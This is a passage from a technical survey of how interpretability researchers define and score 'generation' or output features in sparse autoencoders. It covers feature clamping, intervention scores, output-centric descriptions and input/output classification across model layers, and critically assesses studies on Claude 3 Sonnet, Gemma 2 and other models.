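A token list shows only a feature's direct effect, and for some features, such as the pair that changes the model's confidence, nobody can make sense of the list. The alternative is a causal definition, under which a feature is a generation feature if switching it on gives the model's output some property that a person can describe. The freezer promoter meets this definition, but the freezer detector does so only if switching it on also makes the model write "freezer", which can't be determined from the text on which it is active.

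The main argument for this definition is that calling something a generation feature means it makes certain text more likely, and the most direct way to check this is to activate the feature and read the text. Passages that activate a feature show only a correlation, and the logit weights show only one of perhaps a million routes to the output. An intervention measures the feature's effect through every route, including the final normalisation, without approximation. It also works for properties that no list of tokens can express, such as flattery or bugs in code.

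### Clamping features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known demonstrations come from Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's production models. They wanted to show that a feature's concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour to match. The text that activates a feature can support only the first claim. As they point out, a feature could in principle respond consistently to something yet have no function.

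To test the second claim they "clamped" features, which means fixing an activation at a chosen value $c$ at every token position. They split the stream vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the remainder, changed one activation in the reconstruction, and then added the remainder back. Because the decoder only sums scaled directions, the result is

$$h' = h + (c - a_i)\,v_i.$$

Where the feature is inactive, $a_i$ is zero and the clamp adds $c$ times the feature direction. This procedure discards nothing, unlike the steering procedure of Arad and colleagues.

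One feature was most active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its highest observed activation in the training data, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature for transit infrastructure to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Clamping a feature for insecure code to five times its maximum made the model write a program with a buffer overflow, a well-known type of security flaw. The researchers had based their descriptions of the features on text that activated them, and they clamped the features on prompts where those features were normally inactive, so the procedure did not guarantee that a feature's effect would match its description.

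Templeton and colleagues studied one feature more closely. It was active on a variable misspelt "rihgt" in a short Python program, on similar bugs in two other programming languages, and on errors such as division by zero, but not on typing errors in English prose. This suggests that the feature detects mistakes in code. When they clamped it to a high value on a program without bugs, the model made up an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without it. When they also added one more prompt symbol at the end, the model rewrote the code correctly, though they warn that this result depends on the details of the prompt. A vocabulary projection probably wouldn't reveal any of this, because behaving as if code were broken doesn't correspond to a particular set of tokens.

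Templeton and colleagues report that they typically had to clamp a feature to a value outside its observed range to get interesting results. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times its observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token over and over. They suspect that strong clamps are necessary because a feature is normally active together with several related ones, and the experiment increases only one of them. A feature clamped to ten times its maximum may not behave as it does in ordinary text.

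Templeton and colleagues also ablated features that were active at their natural strengths. They gave the model the sentence "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how much each active feature raised the likelihood of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature the 97th. Across this example and one other, the correlation between a feature's activation and its ablation effect was about 0.12. They call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked, but a correlation that low is a good reason not to infer what a feature does from how active it is.

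The demonstrations show that some features have large, describable effects. We can't estimate from them how many features do, because Templeton and colleagues chose features with straightforward descriptions and judged most of the results by reading them. To sort millions of features, a definition needs a score that a computer can calculate.

### Output features and the intervention score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) supplied both a definition and a score in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which first circulated in 2024. The paper defines an output feature as one that gives the model's output some property that is easy to put into words. This is a matter of degree, because some properties are easier to describe than others. A feature can meet the definition and also be easy to describe by its inputs, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature,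 which activates on mentions of the bridge.

Their main example is feature 157 in an autoencoder at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Activating it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but no simple description covers the text on which it is active. It is active where a word about reputation is likely to come next, perhaps after "The scandal badly damaged the company's". Describing the pattern would require explaining what makes the model expect such a word, which can depend on anything earlier in the passage.

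The difficulty shows in the feature's score. To describe each feature by its inputs, Paulo and colleagues had a language model summarise forty short passages on which the feature was active. They tested the summary with a method called detection, in which a second model receives the summary and a mixture of passages and predicts which ones activate the feature. Summaries assigned to features at random scored about 0.51, as expected from guessing. The reputation feature scored 0.6, while the median for features from autoencoders of this size on the same model was 0.74, and three quarters of them scored above 0.63.

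Paulo and colleagues therefore argue that describing a feature's inputs will get harder as models become more capable and their tasks more difficult, because the description has to approximate everything the model computes before that feature. A description of the feature's effect only has to capture a pattern in the output, which may stay simple for some features. They add that anyone who wants to steer a model needs causal evidence anyway. Input descriptions have predicted causal effects poorly. In 2023 Huang and colleagues examined GPT-2 neurons that GPT-4 had described from activating text, and found that the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts in their descriptions.

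To score a feature's effect, Paulo and colleagues collected forty passages on which it was active, spread evenly from weak to strong activations, and cut each one off at the first token that activated the feature. For each of ten passages, they gave an explainer, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, the passage and the tokens whose probabilities rose most when they turned the feature up, and the explainer wrote a short description such as "numbers". To test the feature, they had the model under study continue each of the other thirty passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature turned up from the last token of the passage onwards.

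A scorer, also based on Llama 3.1 8B, then read each continuation followed by a sentence beginning "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". The researchers measured how probable the scorer found the description as the end of that sentence. The intervention score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p_M(z\mid g)\big]\Big].$$

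$x$ is a passage, $z$ is the description and $M$ is the scorer. $G_I(x)$ and $G(x)$ are the continuations the model might write with and without the intervention, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average. The score is the average rise in the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the description after text written with the intervention, compared with text written without it. For example, if the scorer gives "fruit" a probability of one in 10,000 without the intervention and one in 100 with it, that passage contributes $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. A description like "English words" would score close to zero because it fits both texts equally well.

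Although descriptions and scores both come from interventions, the test isn't circular. The explainer receives only changes in next-token probabilities on ten passages, while the scorer evaluates eight tokens of generated text on thirty other passages, so a description that fits only the first ten will score poorly.

### Matching the strength of interventions

Any direction will get a high score if someone pushes it hard enough. Suppose a random direction happens to have a slightly larger dot product with the unembedding column for "Tuesday" than with any other. At an extreme strength the model will write "Tuesday" after every prompt, and the description "Tuesday" will fit perfectly. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare features only at a fixed strength, which they define as

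$$\sigma(I;\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_I(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the collection of prompts, $p$ is the normal next-token distribution and $p_I$ is the one with the intervention. They search for the activation that gives the chosen KL divergence, halving the range at each step, and stop when they are within 10 percent of it.

This formula puts the normal distribution first, whereas the earlier freezer example put the altered one first. With the normal distribution first, raising the freezer promoter to activation 10 gives a KL divergence of 0.13, and raising it to 20 gives 3.1. With the altered distribution first, the values were 0.51 and 6.4. KL divergences from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same order.

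Matching features by KL divergence equalises only the size of the change. One feature might reach the target divergence at half its usual activation, and another only at twenty times its maximum, an activation level it would never reach in ordinary text.

### The controls, and the comparison with input descriptions

Paulo and colleagues ran the procedure on an autoencoder with random weights and the same number of features, 131,072. This tests whether pushing the model in any direction is enough to produce high scores. The random features' effects were uninterpretable even in late layers, where a feature is closest to the output. The trained features scored higher, and the gap was widest at the stronger interventions.

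A second control kept the trained features but shuffled the descriptions among them. This matters because text written under an intervention tends to be odd, and a scorer might find an "amplified amount" of almost anything more plausible after reading it. The correct descriptions scored higher than the shuffled ones, so the scores depend at least partly on what each feature does.

They then compared these scores with a score for input descriptions called fuzzing. Fuzzing resembles detection, except that the researchers mark particular tokens in each passage and the model has to say whether those tokens activate the feature. At layer 32 the two scores had a slightly negative correlation, so features whose inputs were harder to describe had, on average, effects that were somewhat easier to describe. The correlation would be positive if both scores measured some general quality of a feature.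 Many features that an input-based method would have dismissed as uninterpretable had effects with a clear description.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a causal definition finds features that other methods miss, but the correlation is weak and doesn't hold at every depth. In the early layers, nearly all features had low intervention scores, so there was little for fuzzing to correlate with. There was also little correlation at layer 41, the model's last, and Paulo and colleagues don't know why. In addition, a 70-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions of inputs, while an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the descriptions of effects. A better explainer might have found describable effects in more features.

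### Testing each description on inputs and on outputs

Some features are hard to understand from only the text that activates them or only the output they promote. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but makes the model write about war when amplified. Someone who saw only the activating text would call it a feature for business competition, and someone who saw only the output might expect it to be active in military history. When the activating text and output are considered together, it looks like a feature that promotes "war" in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

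Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that every feature needs a description of both sides, and they compared three ways of writing one. In each case a language model writes the description, but from different evidence:

- MaxAct uses passages on which the feature is most active.
- VocabProj uses the fifty tokens at the top and the fifty at the bottom of the feature's vocabulary projection.
- TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each, averages the change in every token's logit, and uses the twenty tokens at each end of that list.

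Of the three methods, only TokenChange intervenes in the model, so only its token list includes indirect effects. TokenChange needs separate runs of the model for each feature, whereas MaxAct can record the activations of all features in one pass over a corpus. VocabProj doesn't require running the model. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the MLP features of Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct takes roughly 140 times as much computation as VocabProj.

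Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions on about 12,000 features and neurons from four models. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passes if the average activation is higher on the first five. This criterion is lenient, as they acknowledge, because a tiny difference counts as much as a huge one.

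In the output test, the model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four values. The researchers do the same with two other features chosen at random, which gives three sets of twelve texts. A judge, GPT-4o mini, reads the original feature's description and picks the set that matches it. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed Paulo and colleagues in fixing the KL divergence, at 0.25 and 0.5. Doubling these values on 800 features gave similar results, but the text degenerated further.

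The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed each test in two of the settings.

| Method | Output test, residual stream features of Gemma-2 2B | Input test, neurons of Llama-3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| MaxAct | 49.2 | 85.6 |
| VocabProj | 56.5 | 71.2 |
| TokenChange | 54.9 | 74.0 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | – |

Across all the models and types of feature, MaxAct was better at predicting what activates a feature, and the two output-based methods were better at predicting its effect on the output. On the output test, the difference between VocabProj and TokenChange was within the margin of error of about 2 points, so TokenChange's intervention had no clear advantage in this setting over the much simpler projection. VocabProj improved from early to later layers.

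The output scores look less impressive after correcting for guessing. If the judge matched some descriptions to the right texts and guessed the rest, a score of 56.5 percent means that it matched about 35 percent, compared with about 24 percent for MaxAct. So for most features, no description was good enough for the judge to pick the right set of texts from three. Some of these features may have no describable effect at these strengths. The test is also noisy, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues say, and twelve short texts may not be enough to reveal a subtle effect.

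The test is also too broad to define a generation feature. Two of the four clamping values are negative, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between concepts that a feature promotes and those it suppresses. A feature that makes years less likely when activated could therefore pass with the description "years", although a generation feature for years should make them more likely.

### Whether every feature needs two descriptions

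Combining the methods generally produced the best descriptions on both tests. For the residual stream features of Gemma-2 2B, MaxAct alone passed the input test about 57 percent of the time, and adding evidence from either VocabProj or TokenChange raised this to about 67 percent. Surprisingly, knowing what a feature promotes helped to predict what activates it. This may be because a generation feature is often active just before the tokens it promotes, so sentences containing those tokens tend to activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description simply gives the model that writes the sentences more chances to include an activating token.

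They also read the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features side by side, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects of the feature that made sense together. For example, one feature's input description was about political events and milestones, and its output description was about days, weeks and months. For another 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. For the remaining 13, the two had no clear relation.

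This supports a weaker claim than the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues make. For about four in ten of these features, a second description added little. All 100 had passed both tests, so the sample doesn't show how often the two descriptions match among features in general. But nobody can tell in advance which features need only one description, so someone who wants to know what a feature does to the output has to look at the output at least once.

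The argument is strongest for features with no known inputs. Up to 29 percent of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders were "dead", meaning they were not active on any text in the dataset. MaxAct has no activating examples from which to describe a dead feature, but a researcher can still clamp the feature and see what the model writes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the output-based descriptions and token lists of 1,850 dead features to construct inputs that might activate them. For each feature, they had Gemini write 150 sentences and assembled another 1,450 sequences from the listed tokens. They found at least one activating input for 62 percent of the residual stream features and 9 percent of the MLP features.

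So a "dead" feature may just be one whose inputs are missing from the dataset. The result is weaker evidence about generation. In 73 percent of the successful cases, the input that worked was a start-of-text marker followed by a single token from the lists, while the written sentences worked in only 12 percent. Because Gemma 2 has tied embeddings, many of the revived features may only detect the token, and their token lists would then reflect their inputs rather than their effects.

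### Having a model put an injected feature into words

All these methods give a model some evidence about a feature, whether passages or tokens, and ask it to guess what they have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* skips this step. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, add a feature direction to a language model's own activations and train the model to say what the feature is. The model reads a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation. At a chosen layer, the researchers change the stream vector at several positions of that prompt:

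$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length of $v_i$ gives every feature direction the same length. The number $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the stream vectors at those positions, and $\alpha$, normally 0.2, sets the strength. The direction is the only information about the feature that the model receives. Meng and colleagues then train the layers after the injection on up to 48,000 features with known descriptions. They took these from Neuronpedia, a public website of features, and filtered them for quality.

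To test the trained model, a second language model judged whether its answers for new features agreed with the Neuronpedia descriptions. The best version, built on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, agreed in 52.3 percent of cases on a broad sample of features and in 56.1 percent on a sample with stricter quality requirements. It agreed in 80.5 percent of cases on a third sample, which contained features that come early in the autoencoder's numbering and that the autoencoder's training prioritised. Without training for this task, the same model agreed in only 1.2 to 2.5 percent of cases. Training on 1,500 features was enough to reach 36 percent on the broad sample.

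The trained model also worked on features from a smaller autoencoder at the same layer, with 64.4 percent agreement on the broad sample. Some of its answers were more precise than the reference descriptions. For example, Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the model answered "forever", which was always the token that most activated the feature. When Meng and colleagues injected a feature for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model answered "love of coffee".

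When researchers switch a feature on and the model produces a description of it, the description depends on the model's training as well as on the feature, so this isn't an ideal causal test. The Neuronpedia descriptions used in training come from text that activates the feature. The model therefore learns to name a feature's inputs, and the agreement score measures how well it does that. Meng and colleagues say that agreement doesn't establish that an explanation is correct. The experiment does show that the feature direction often contains enough information to recover a description of the inputs, without the encoder or any text. This fits the finding that input and output descriptions are often similar.

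The method worked less well in later layers. With 12,000 training features, agreement on the broad sample fell from 48.1 percent at layer 16 of the 27-billion-parameter model to 24.5 percent at layer 53. Meng and colleagues point out that a late injection leaves the model fewer layers to work out an answer, and that each layer has a different autoencoder. Generation features could also play a part, since Paulo and colleagues found that the effects of late features are the easiest to describe. For example, Bricken and colleagues' feature for "the" in mathematical prose promotes words like "denominator". If a feature like this were injected and the model answered "denominator", the judge would compare that answer with a description about the word "the" and probably mark it wrong.

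## Dividing features into input features and output features

In 2025, Arad and colleagues proposed a way to sort features by role without first describing each one. They define input features as those that mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, and output features as those that mainly act by directly influencing the tokens it writes. They claim that a feature rarely has both roles, and that the two kinds tend to occur at different depths of the model.

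People who want to steer a model towards a concept, such as freezers, usually look for a feature whose activating text mentions it, but this search finds features that detect the concept as easily as features that promote it. Arad and colleagues wanted to find good features for steering with a test that needed little enough computation to run on every candidate. They also wanted to avoid written descriptions of features, which can be too broad or miss cases, so both of their scores use only tokens.

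### Two scores from one list of tokens

Both scores start from the 20 tokens at the top of the feature's vocabulary projection, a list written here as $\ell$. For the input score, Arad and colleagues took between 20 and 100 passages from Neuronpedia on which the feature was strongly active, and noted the token in each passage where the activation was highest. The score is the share of these tokens that are in the list:

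$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|},$$

where $T$ is the collection of highest-activation tokens. Suppose the freezer detector has 45 passages and is most active on "freezer" in 30 of them, on "Freezer" in 7 and on "icebox" in 8. If the list contains the first two words but not the third, the input score is 37/45, or 0.82. Repeated tokens have to count separately for the published scores to make sense. One feature has a score of 0.822, and a list of 20 tokens could not produce that number if each token counted only once, because no fraction with a numerator of 20 or less rounds to it.

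The output score requires an intervention. Arad and colleagues gave the model the prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then looked up the 20 tokens in the new next-token distribution and kept only the most probable one. If that token has probability $p$ and is in place $r$ among all the tokens in the vocabulary $V$, then

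$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}}.$$

Without the intervention, a word like "freezer" has almost no chance of following "In my experience,". The last term is therefore close to zero, and leaving it out saves a run of the model. Computing one feature's score takes about six seconds on one GPU.

The factor in brackets makes almost no difference, although it seems to give more weight to tokens with a high rank. The table shows the calculation for a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens.

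| Rank of the best token | Its probability | Rank factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.999996 | 0.799997 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.99996 | 0.019999 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.996 | 0.0000996 |
| 100,000 | 0.00000001 | 0.6 | 0.000000006 |

The factor falls well below 1 only for tokens that the model would practically never write. A token ranked $r$ has $r - 1$ tokens at least as probable as it is, so its probability $p$ is at most $1/r$. Multiplying by the factor therefore lowers the probability by $p\,r/|V|$, which is at most $1/|V|$, or 0.000004 in this example. The output score is effectively the probability of the most likely token in the list after amplification.

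The score therefore depends on a single token, which favours features for one word over features for a large class of words. A feature that gives one token a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8, but a feature that gives each of the 20 tokens in its list a probability of 0.04 scores only 0.04, although their combined probability is also 0.8. A feature that spreads its effect evenly over 2,000 tokens, as a feature for words in capitals might, cannot score above 0.0005.

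The output score also misses any effect that isn't reflected in the list. The Claude 3 Sonnet feature that made the model invent error messages and the pair of features that change the model's confidence would probably score close to zero. Suppression features would also score low, since the list contains only the tokens that a feature promotes. So a high output score is good evidence that a feature promotes the tokens on its list, at least under strong amplification, but a feature with a low score may still have a large effect on the output.

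A low input score has the same weakness. A feature can have clear inputs and still score low, because a high score also requires the activating tokens to be ones that the vocabulary projection returns. For example, Bricken and colleagues' feature for "the" in mathematical prose has inputs that are easy to describe, but its input score is zero if "the" is not among the returned tokens.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for residual-stream features in the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They drew 100 features at random from each layer, for a total of 2,600 in the smaller model and 4,200 in the larger one. They did not study features from attention blocks or MLPs, or other model families.

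### "Primary" and "hair"

Two examples show how the scores distinguish input features from output features. Feature 9508, in layer 8, has five spellings of "primary" at the top of its list. It is most active on that word, and has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Feature 8827, in layer 22, has forms of "hair" at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808.

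Arad and colleagues had the model continue "She saw a" with each feature turned up to several strengths. At a low strength, neither feature had a visible effect, and the model wrote the same sentence about a woman in black clothes with either one. At a well-chosen strength, the "hair" feature led to a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. At a higher strength, the model wrote "hair" over and over. The "primary" feature at high strength made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "education" or "primary school".

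They interpret this last text as the model continuing as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature adds a direction to the stream that normally means "the current word is 'primary'", and the later layers use it to predict the word that usually follows, "school". If the feature stays on at the next position, the model again continues as if it had just read "primary", which may be why "school" keeps coming back.

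The "primary" feature therefore does change the next token, since switching it on makes "school" more likely. Under a purely causal definition, it could count as a generation feature for "school". The method of Paulo and colleagues, which starts from whichever tokens became more probable, might well have described it that way. Its output score is almost zero because the tokens that became probable were not in its list.

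An input feature, in this classification, can strongly affect the output. The "hair" feature's list contains the word that the model is about to write, while the "primary" feature's list contains a word that the model treats as already written. This matters for steering, because someone who picks a feature by its list will get "hair" from the first and "school" from the second.

The comparison includes one more text, which Arad and colleagues label as showing no steering effect. With the "primary" feature at medium strength, the model wrote that she saw "a teacher who was responsible for teaching her son". A teacher and a child are related to primary school. We can't distinguish a weak effect from a coincidence with one sample, but counting list tokens would miss the effect even if it were real.

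### Why few features score high on both

Arad and colleagues plotted the two scores against each other and found that most features scored high on one measure and near zero on the other. This is their evidence that features rarely have both roles.

Part of this result follows from using the same list for both scores. To score high on both, a feature's 20 tokens must include both the words it is active on and the word it makes the model write next. But text seldom repeats a word immediately, so a feature that was active on "hair" and promoted "hair" would make the model's predictions worse nearly everywhere it was active. Even a feature with clear inputs and a clear effect will therefore tend to score high on only one of the two scores.

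Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and promotes "cute" and "lovely". If its list contains only the affectionate words, its input score is zero and it is classified as an output feature. That label leaves out the fact that the feature responds to mentions of cats. In their view, a description should capture the step from input to output, here from mentions of cats to affectionate language.

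To see how common such steps are, Liu and colleagues built an agent, a language model with access to tools, that describes a feature's inputs, its effect when amplified on text that activates it, and the connection between the two. They applied it to features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The descriptions of input and effect differed in meaning for 70.7 percent of the features where the agent found reliable descriptions of both. The same language model wrote the descriptions and did most of the judging, but a second model given the same evidence agreed with 87 percent of its decisions on whether an output description passed. Liu and colleagues also report an "Input score" and an "Output score", but these grade written descriptions and can't be compared with the scores of Arad and colleagues.

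Gur-Arieh and colleagues found something similar in a sample of 100 features whose two descriptions had both passed their tests. For 59 of these features, the two descriptions were not alike. Neither study's figure applies to features in general, because both studies kept only features with two good descriptions. But many features evidently have inputs and an effect that can both be described, and that differ in content. The plot of the two scores supports a narrower conclusion, that a feature's list seldom matches both the words before it and the words after it.

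The plot also contains some exceptions with two high scores. Arad and colleagues call these hybrid features and show five from Gemma-2-2B. The last two columns of the table give a word the model wrote when they amplified the feature, and that word's place in the feature's list.

| Layer | Top of the list | Input score | Output score | Word written | Its place in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
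| 3 | have | 0.911 | 0.126 | been | 10 |
| 13 | entered | 0.778 | 0.387 | into | 18 |
| 17 | long | 0.867 | 0.354 | term | 16 |
| 18 | contact | 0.867 | 0.215 | lenses | 18 |
| 20 | missions | 0.867 | 0.299 | statement | 7 |

In every case the model continued from the word at the top of the list, as it did with "primary". It wrote "lenses" as if it had just read "contact", and the ungrammatical "She saw a into a room" as if it had just read a form of "enter". Unlike the "primary" feature, these features happen to have the follow-on word in their lists, usually near the bottom. If the lists had contained five tokens instead of 20, none of the five words in the table would have counted, and most of these features would probably have looked like ordinary input features.

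The hybrids may still differ from early detectors in being partway between registering a word and predicting the next one. For example, the "contact" feature gives "lenses" the 18th-highest logit weight in the whole vocabulary. Five examples are too few to establish this difference, however.

Arad and colleagues tested the idea that such features produce follow-on words with a measure called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For two words $x$ and $y$,

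$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the two words occur together and the denominator is how often they would do so by chance. Suppose "contact" is one word in 10,000 and "lenses" is one in 100,000. By chance, the pair "contact lenses" would make up one in a billion pairs of neighbouring words. If it actually makes up one in a million, the ratio is 1,000 and the PMI, using natural logarithms, is 6.9. A PMI of zero means that the words occur together no more often than chance, and a negative one means less often.

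Arad and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the top token of each feature's list and the list tokens that the model wrote under steering. Features with an input score of at least 0.1 had clearly higher PMI, whatever their output score. Features with a low input score and an output score of at least 0.1 had a negative average PMI. Arad and colleagues attribute the negative average to these features often making the model repeat the top token, since a word seldom follows itself in ordinary text. They conclude that hybrids may be less suitable for steering than their output scores suggest.

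The result fits the examples, but the sample is small and selective. The analysis used precomputed PMI values from a corpus of web text and excluded pairs without a value, leaving 100 to 200 pairs for each model. Many lists contain capitalised variants, foreign words and word fragments, which are less likely to have a value.

### Choosing features by their output score

To find out whether the output score identifies good features for steering, Arad and colleagues had the models continue 50 short openings, such as "The legend goes that", by up to 20 tokens. They define generation success as the average number of list tokens in each continuation:

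$$\text{Gen Success} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} |\{t \in s : t \in \ell\}|,$$

where $S$ is the set of generated texts. If 50 continuations contain 60 list tokens between them, the generation success is 1.2.

A model that kept repeating "hair hair hair" would score very well on this measure, so after trying twelve steering strengths for each feature, they rejected any that gave a generation success above 3. From the rest, they chose the strength with the highest ratio of generation success to perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model, here Gemma-2-9B, and is low for fluent text.

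Generation success averaged about 0.5 to 0.6 across all features in the two models, or roughly one list token in every two continuations. When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.9, the average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4. Most of the improvement came from discarding the features with the lowest output scores. A threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 percent of all features and raised the average by around 0.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement.

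This test is weaker than it may look, because the output score and generation success count the same 20 tokens, and the output score's prompt, "In my experience,", is also one of the 50 openings. The experiment does show that one probability, measured on one prompt at an extreme strength, predicts whether the listed words will appear in longer, fairly fluent text on 49 other prompts at gentler strengths. That was not guaranteed, since a feature might have gone directly from no effect to endless repetition. But the experiment can't show that features with low output scores fail to steer. The "primary" feature could make every continuation about schools and still have a generation success of zero.

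The sample texts in the paper's appendix also need caution, because they partly compare weak steering with strong steering. Three features for "engineers", "machines" and "exposure" have output scores of 0, and the texts generated with them are about shoes, an architect's ambitions and children's breakfasts. All three were steered at a strength of 0.2, the lowest of the twelve strengths. A feature whose list tokens never appear has a ratio of zero at every strength, so the procedure may have chosen the lowest by default. The successful examples, such as a feature for "profile" that made the model give advice about profile pictures, used strengths of 1.6 to 6.

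Judging the text itself would give better evidence. Arad and colleagues report that filtering by output score also raised the average score on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model grades steered text. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) and Liu and colleagues each describe a feature-selection method that outperformed the output score.

### The change from early to late layers

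The scores changed greatly with depth in both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. In the layers between (13 to about 16 in the 26-layer model), both scores were low. Arad and colleagues suggest that these features may have intermediate roles, neither purely tied to the input nor strongly connected to the output.

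Depth explains some of the benefit of filtering. When Arad and colleagues looked only at features from later layers, average generation success was about 0.8 before filtering, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for features from all layers. Keeping only the features with the highest output scores raised it to the same 1.1 to 1.4 as before. Choosing features by layer alone is therefore better than choosing at random, and using the output score as well improves the choice further.

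The rise in output scores with depth has at least two possible explanations. Late features may be a different kind of feature. But a late feature also has fewer layers after it that could transform its direction, so its list is more likely to match the tokens it actually promotes. An early feature acts mostly through later layers, so its effect can fall on tokens outside its list, as with the "primary" feature. It would then get a low score even if its effect were large and consistent.

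Lerner, Balcells and colleagues give some support to this explanation in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*. They compared the features of autoencoders in neighbouring layers and found that many features pass through from one layer to the next, while some become more specialised later on. If a feature for "hair" kept the same direction from the middle of the model to the end, its output score could still rise along the way. This overlap between layers also means that 100 features from one layer and 100 from the next are not 200 entirely separate cases.

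The high input scores in early layers depend on Gemma 2's tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Researchers often find vocabulary projection uninterpretable in early layers, and Arad and colleagues respond by pointing to coherent lists in layers 0 and 1. For instance, the list for one layer 1 feature contains "cleared", "clearing" and "clearance", and the feature is most active on "cleared" and "clearing". But with tied embeddings, lists like this may show only what the features detect. In a model with separate matrices, a detector for "cleared" might have an unreadable list and an input score of zero. However, Liu and Deng found a similar division from weights alone in Llama-3.1-8B, which has separate matrices, by comparing encoder vectors with the input embeddings and decoder vectors with the unembedding.

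Work on whole layers and neurons supports the general order. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families, which had up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy without retraining. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, while the middle layers were remarkably robust. From this and further experiments, Lad and colleagues hypothesize that models process text in four stages:

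- Detokenization: early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes disproportionately to the last few tokens.
- Feature engineering: the model builds up more abstract features from the context. Applying the unembedding to the stream after each of these layers gives a prediction that hardly gets closer to the final one.
- Prediction ensembling: from about the halfway point, the model turns these features into candidates for the next token. Prediction neurons, the kind that Gurnee and colleagues had identified by the shape of their logit weights, become common here.
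- Residual sharpening: in the last few layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the next-token distribution becomes more concentrated.

Input features in the early layers and output features in the late ones fit this order well. Lad and colleagues studied different models and counted neurons based on their weights, so their finding that promotion of the next token begins after the midpoint doesn't depend on Gemma, sparse autoencoders or tenfold amplification. However, both studies rely on the unembedding, so neither would detect a component that promotes tokens only through later layers.

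The scores match the stages less well in the middle layers. Arad and colleagues found that both scores were low between about half and two thirds of the way through the model, where Lad and colleagues report that prediction neurons are already appearing. Feature engineering mostly happens earlier, in layers where the Gemma features still had high input scores. The mismatch may come from differences between the models or from comparing neurons with features. Lad and colleagues also warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can occur at once, and that particular kinds of token may go through the stages differently. The last stage has no counterpart in either score, because the output score doesn't measure suppression.

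Some researchers now build the depth pattern into their methods. In *SAE Interprets MoE*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 to label features from layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 48-layer model that sends each token to a few of its many specialised sub-networks. For each feature, they gave GPT-5.5 ten activating passages, the ten tokens the feature promotes most, the ten it suppresses most, and the layer's depth. They told it that shallow layers tend to contain input features, middle layers abstract ones and deep layers output features, and that labels for output features should begin with "Say" or "Don't Say".

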